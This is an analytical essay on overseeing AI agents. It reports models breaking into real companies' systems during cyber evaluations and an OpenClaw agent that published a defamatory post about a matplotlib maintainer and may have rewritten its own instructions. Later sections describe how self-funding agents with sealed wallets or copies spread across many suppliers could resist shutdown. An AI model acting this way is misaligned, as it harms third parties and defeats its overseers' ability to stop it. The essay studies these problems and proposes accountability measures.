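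Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's reason was that its safety checks had worked as intended, since Gemini had stopped by itself in each case before doing further damage. Stopping was better than continuing, which Claude did, but Gemini stopped only after it had got in, and a model's own restraint is not human oversight. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, at least seven weeks after Gemini's break-ins.

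On 7 August a journalist asked Irregular whether other clients were affected. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to give details because the investigation was continuing. Irregular had told all the affected developers by then, so it presumably knew about Google, but the public didn't find out until six weeks later.

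Irregular paused the evaluations and later said it had fixed all known issues on its side. OpenAI, relying partly on what Irregular had told it, reported that safeguards were now in place and that the affected third parties had been notified. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said Google had made sure the three companies knew what had happened and had worked with its partner on changes to the testing process. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations.

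Outsiders can't easily judge whether these changes are enough. Irregular described its measures in a blog post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, and promised a longer paper on good practice. A critic quoted by The Record objected that the post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the corrections, and contained nothing an outside reader could falsify.

Irregular told CyberScoop that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic evaluation, so it can't simply disconnect every test. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic. If a model without safeguards has a live connection, someone needs to watch the run and be able to end it. A developer and its tester could specify in their contract which of them employs that person, and require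 the other to check before each test that the person is present.

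## Agents whose owner cannot be found

Irregular and the AI developers left it unclear who should have been watching their tests, but the organisations the models broke into could find out which companies were involved. With some agents, outsiders can't identify the owner. The owner may be hiding behind a false name, or may have started the agent and then died or lost interest. There may also be no single owner, because thousands of people vote on what the software does or because its code runs on a network where nobody can change it. Only an owner hiding behind a false name can still watch and stop the agent, if someone manages to reach them.

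### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to propose a change to matplotlib, a free charting library. The proposal responded to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, rejected the proposal because the project requires a person who understands the code to be involved in every contribution. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had also reserved the task for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to do it himself.

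The agent researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It speculated that he felt threatened and presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the comments he saw online supported the agent. Days later, the agent was still offering code to other projects, and nobody had claimed ownership of it.

The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymously, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post containing parts of the operator's statement. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was a copy of OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts. The operator switched it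 between models from several companies.

The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional".

The agent also had a file called SOUL.md, which describes an OpenClaw agent's personality and can be rewritten by the agent. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. The only firm rule was not to be obnoxious or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game." The file didn't mention attacking anyone. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech had appeared, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions.

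Nobody has verified this account. One sentence in it reads as if the operator did tell the agent what to say, though a "not" is probably missing. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is MJ Rathbun's activity record, in another post copied by the AI Incident Database. It shows 59 hours of unbroken activity, with the attack published eight hours in. That is good evidence of software, but the operator could still have sent a short message during those eight hours. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical. It calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had been posing as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

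Shambaugh thinks it hardly matters which explanation is true, because harassment has become easy either way. He is right about the harm, but the explanations describe different failures of oversight. If the operator ordered the attack, they controlled the agent and misused it, whereas an operator who never looked failed to supervise it. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the American rule that a principal is liable for harm caused by negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent, and suggests a comparable rule could apply to AI agents. Such a rule would probably cover the inattentive operator. Under either explanation, the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and gave no reason.

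### Six days in which someone could have stopped it

The operator could have stopped the agent at any time, and eventually did after Shambaugh asked. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server it ran on. Deleting them stopped the agent but probably also destroyed the best evidence of who had written what. Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

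Several companies could have acted against this OpenClaw agent. GitHub, where it published its code, comments and blog, could have suspended its account. The hosting company could have switched off its server. The model companies could have refused its requests, though each saw only part of its work. The blog post *Tech Things* argues that outsiders have no obvious way to act against OpenClaw agents because the software runs on local machines, but this agent ran on a rented server.

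These companies may also have known who the operator was, since people usually pay for servers and commercial models with a card. In the United States, the victim of an anonymous attack can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order companies to disclose the name. Courts generally want some evidence for the claim first, and the process can take months, so victims can often hold an anonymous owner responsible for an agent, but seldom in time to stop it. Shambaugh complained that there was "zero traceability", which was true for him that week, but a court might have been able to identify the operator.

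### When the owner has gone

Suppose a retired engineer dies while an OpenClaw agent is running on his laptop. His executor takes control of the laptop and, legally, the agent, but may not know that the agent exists. It could keep answering his email until somebody closes the laptop or the bank cancels the card that pays for the model. Most abandoned agents will eventually stop because their bills go unpaid, even if nobody notices they are running.

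An agent that earns its own money might keep running without an owner to pay for it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents whose owners die, describes agents that trade, sell analysis or issue digital tokens, and use the proceeds to pay for computing. Such an agent has a cryptocurrency wallet, and anyone with the wallet's secret key can spend from it. If the wallet holds $900 and the agent spends $3 a day, it can run for 900 days if it earns $2 a day, or indefinitely if it earns $3.

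Spore.fun, launched in 2024, is a working example. Its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their costs, and create successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites a study that found some survived and others died out under market pressure.

Whether such an agent is independent depends partly on who holds its keys, who pays for its computing and who can change its code. Systems like Spore.fun can generate the key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip. The person who started the agent then can't extract the key or sign the agent's payments. The agent pays for its own computing as long as it earns enough. Even if the key is sealed, someone may still be able to change the code, depending on what the creator locked before launch.

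Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the press called an AI millionaire, could not spend money without its creator, Andy Ayrey, who controlled its wallet. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024, and strangers gave it tokens that rose sharply in value.

An agent with a sealed key still needs a machine to run on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets the agent make payments without anyone's approval, but the server's operator can still shut it down. The operator may also be able to restart a sealed agent from an earlier saved state, which erases what it has done since. The operator therefore has some control over the agent, even without being able to read its memory or take its money.

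None of this makes the server's operator legally responsible for the agent. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) imagines an AI called Orphan, created by a company called Parent, and suggests that Parent could be strictly liable for what Orphan does, even if careful programming could not have prevented it. Victims would then have someone to sue, as long as Parent still exists and they can find it. Parent would also have a reason to build a shutdown mechanism into Orphan before releasing it, which is probably the proposal's greatest benefit for oversight.

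*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) starts from the case where nobody can find a human sponsor, and argues that the law may need to give the AI some default legal status. A victim could then sue the agent and claim the money in its wallet. But if nobody can extract the wallet's key, the court can't collect the money. Legal status would also provide only a defendant, so someone would still have to watch the agent.

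### Token holders who vote

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members run software by voting with digital tokens. The programs they vote on, called smart contracts, run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. A DAO could own an agent, choose its instructions and pay its bills.

*CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2023) concerned software for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. The company that built it, bZeroX, handed control to token holders in August 2021, and one of its founders told them that regulators would then have nobody who could comply with their demands. In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined the founders and sued the token holders' organization, the Ooki DAO, for offering this trading illegally. The DAO had no address, so the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted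 a notice in its online forum.

Judge William Orrick ruled in December 2022 that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, like a club that has never registered as a company. He also ordered the CFTC to serve the two founders, who were known to hold tokens. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 he ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and told it to shut down its website.

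The decision is a weaker precedent than a contested one because nobody argued the DAO's side at the end. It also concerned only the DAO and did not settle whether each token holder had to pay. In March 2023, in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, another Californian case about the same software, a federal judge allowed victims of a theft to argue that the token holders were partners, who can each be liable for the whole loss.

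If an agent belonged to a DAO like this one, its victims would have someone to sue, but it might still have no effective overseer. The CFTC counted holders who had voted as members, and Commissioner Summer Mersinger objected that this would discourage people from taking part. That is a serious problem for oversight, because holders would risk liability by voting to stop a dangerous agent but not by ignoring it. Voting is also slow: if a DAO's rules gave members three days to vote, an agent as busy as MJ Rathbun could finish 59 hours of work before the result. A DAO could solve this by electing a few people with the power to pause its agent immediately.

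### Code that nobody can change

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) concerned Tornado Cash, software that mixes cryptocurrency from many people so that outsiders can't tell whose money is whose. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or remove its main smart contracts, so no vote could alter them. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and six users sued.

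The law allows the Treasury to block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The appeals court held in November 2024 that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. It added that the sanctions hadn't stopped the North Koreans from using the code. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The court's reasoning covers only the contracts that nobody could change. People who build or run services around such code can still be responsible for what they do. In August 2025, for example, a jury convicted the Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on two other charges.

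An AI agent is unlikely to become as hard to stop as Tornado Cash. A smart contract can run on a blockchain, but Allen and colleagues consider today's blockchains poorly suited to the storage and computing that AI needs. The agent's model therefore has to run on somebody's machines. An unchangeable smart contract might give the agent $50 a day for computing. Nobody could cancel the allowance, and under *Van Loon* the contract might not be property that the Treasury could block. But a company selling the agent computing could still refuse the money.

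### The companies an agent still depends on

If the owner can't or won't act, these companies may be able to:

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | How the agent could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | The text the agent sends, and the customer's account | The agent's requests to its models | Use another company's model, or an open-weight one |
| Hosting company | Who pays, how much computing the agent uses and where it connects | The machine | Run a copy elsewhere |
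| Cryptocurrency exchange | Its customers' identities, and payments on public blockchains | Withdrawals from accounts it holds | Pay suppliers directly in cryptocurrency |
| Domain registrar | The contact details given for a web address | The web address | Use a new address or post on someone else's site |

The hosting company usually has the most useful power, because the agent can't do anything without a machine. But the company may know very little about what the agent is doing, especially if the agent runs in a sealed environment. The model company can read the agent's requests but is easy to replace.

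A cryptocurrency exchange can do the most when the agent or its owner wants to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. It normally has to check its customers' identities, so it may be able to connect a wallet to a person. It can't reverse a payment between two wallets it doesn't hold. A domain registrar has the least control over an agent. It could take a fraudulent shop offline by suspending its web address, but doing this to MJ Rathbun would not have stopped the agent from submitting code on GitHub. Shutting down Ooki DAO's website didn't remove its smart contracts from the blockchain.

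An agent can also make itself harder to shut down by running copies with several suppliers. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes decentralised networks that sell computing power from many suppliers. If an agent had copies with 20 suppliers and 19 of them shut their copies down, the last copy could still post, trade and buy more computing power. To stop the agent, the suppliers would need to know that they were all hosting it.

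These companies often have no duty to look for a problem. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, and a host that ignores a clear report can lose its protection from liability. American law generally protects websites from claims over what others post. Lawmakers wrote both sets of rules for content, and the rules don't clearly cover a report that an agent is guessing passwords.

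If hosts had to act on every complaint, a business could get a competitor's agent shut down by inventing one. A better rule would require the host to pause an agent after a credible report of serious harm, preserve its records and give the customer a chance to respond. Preserving the records matters because an owner about to be identified has a reason to delete them.

### An identifier for every agent

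Identification would make it easier to send a report about an agent to the right company. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier, linked to information such as who runs it, any past incidents and which other agents it has started. Digital signatures would make an identifier harder to alter or attach to a different agent.

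In one of their examples, which resembles the matplotlib case, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can block it, but it can move on to the next one, and a forum's own records don't show what it did elsewhere. With an identifier, all the forums could report the same agent to the company that runs it, which could investigate and shut it down. In another example, an agent starts several others to make scam phone calls, and the police use the links between their identifiers to trace the agents back to one user.

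The proposal works best for hosted agents, because the company that runs the agent can issue the identifier and respond to complaints. Chan and colleagues leave the details for self-hosted agents to future work, but they suggest Let's Encrypt as a model. It automatically issues the certificates that websites use for secure connections. But an automatic certificate mainly proves control of a web address. A similar certificate for MJ Rathbun could have confirmed what everyone already knew, that the same agent wrote the code and the blog post, but it would not have shown who was behind the agent.

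Registration would link an agent to a responsible person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a two-level proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records its function, its responsible deployer and the data it may use, and gives the deployer legal protections to encourage registration. The paper itself proposes tying each registered agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define its authority, so an agent with no such person behind it couldn't register. The paper also notes that the EU's existing register of high-risk systems probably leaves out most agents. It would have left out MJ Rathbun, since fixing bugs in a charting library is not a high-risk use.

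*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes compulsory registration for agents that take economically significant actions. An agent would have to show credentials from a registered entity, called an A-corp, and the businesses it dealt with would have to check them. A business that didn't check might share liability for any harm the agent caused, and financial firms might have to turn away unregistered agents. Like the American rule for brokers, this puts the duty on someone the regulator can find.

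### Who would avoid registering

A scammer won't voluntarily register an agent. Compulsory checks solve this problem only when the agent needs something from a business that carries them out. An unregistered agent might struggle to open a brokerage account, but it could still use an open-weight model running on a home computer, pay in cryptocurrency and post on a website that doesn't carry out checks.

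An unregistered agent could also claim to be a person. *How to Count AIs* says people acting for themselves would face no new identity checks. That will be hard to guarantee, because a website can't reject unregistered agents unless it can tell them from people. As an interim measure, Chan and colleagues suggest puzzles meant to be solvable only by people, but they accept that software is getting better at solving them. A website that strictly enforced the rule against unregistered agents might end up asking everyone for identification. That seems reasonable for a large bank transfer, but requiring it for comments on GitHub would end anonymous participation by people in order to catch a few agents.

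Registration also creates records that others can misuse. Chan and colleagues warn that businesses could use identifiers to track an agent from site to site, much as cookies track people, and that governments could force companies to reveal who is using a particular system. *How to Count AIs* would reduce the first risk by showing a shop only the A-corp's name and revealing the owner's identity only to investigators. This wouldn't protect owners from a government that misuses the records or from a leak from the register.

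*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal identifiers, or use them to target particular agents and their users. If a thief used the retired engineer's identifier for a fraud, investigators would first blame the engineer. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence.

The cost of registration depends on what gets registered. Chan and colleagues define a running copy as roughly one chat session, so someone who gave an agent five separate tasks a day could create 1,825 identifiers a year. Software can issue these for almost nothing, but nobody could afford to check a person's identity each time. It would be cheaper to verify the owner once and let the software issue identifiers under that registration. Even a single check might discourage hobbyists who run free software, most of whom do no harm.

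*Tech Things* would instead require the large model companies to verify their customers. Every company whose model MJ Rathbun used would then have known who was paying for it, and a court could have got the name from any of them. But as Shambaugh points out, controls at the large companies don't apply to open models that people run on their own computers.

These objections are strong enough to rule out a universal register for now. Chan and colleagues reach a similar view. They recommend limited experiments where agents make large payments or contact people, and they would let agents without identifiers keep using services, perhaps with a limit on how often they can do so. Compulsory registration makes most sense for payments, because banks and exchanges already check identities and the possible losses are large.

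For an agent like MJ Rathbun, a working contact address might be enough to get it stopped, since Shambaugh managed that without learning the operator's name. A website that allows agents could require each one to have an address that forwards complaints to its owner without revealing the owner's identity. It could then suspend the agent if nobody replied within a day. Under this rule, GitHub might have stopped MJ Rathbun about five days sooner. The attack would still have appeared, and an agent posing as a person would not have given an address.
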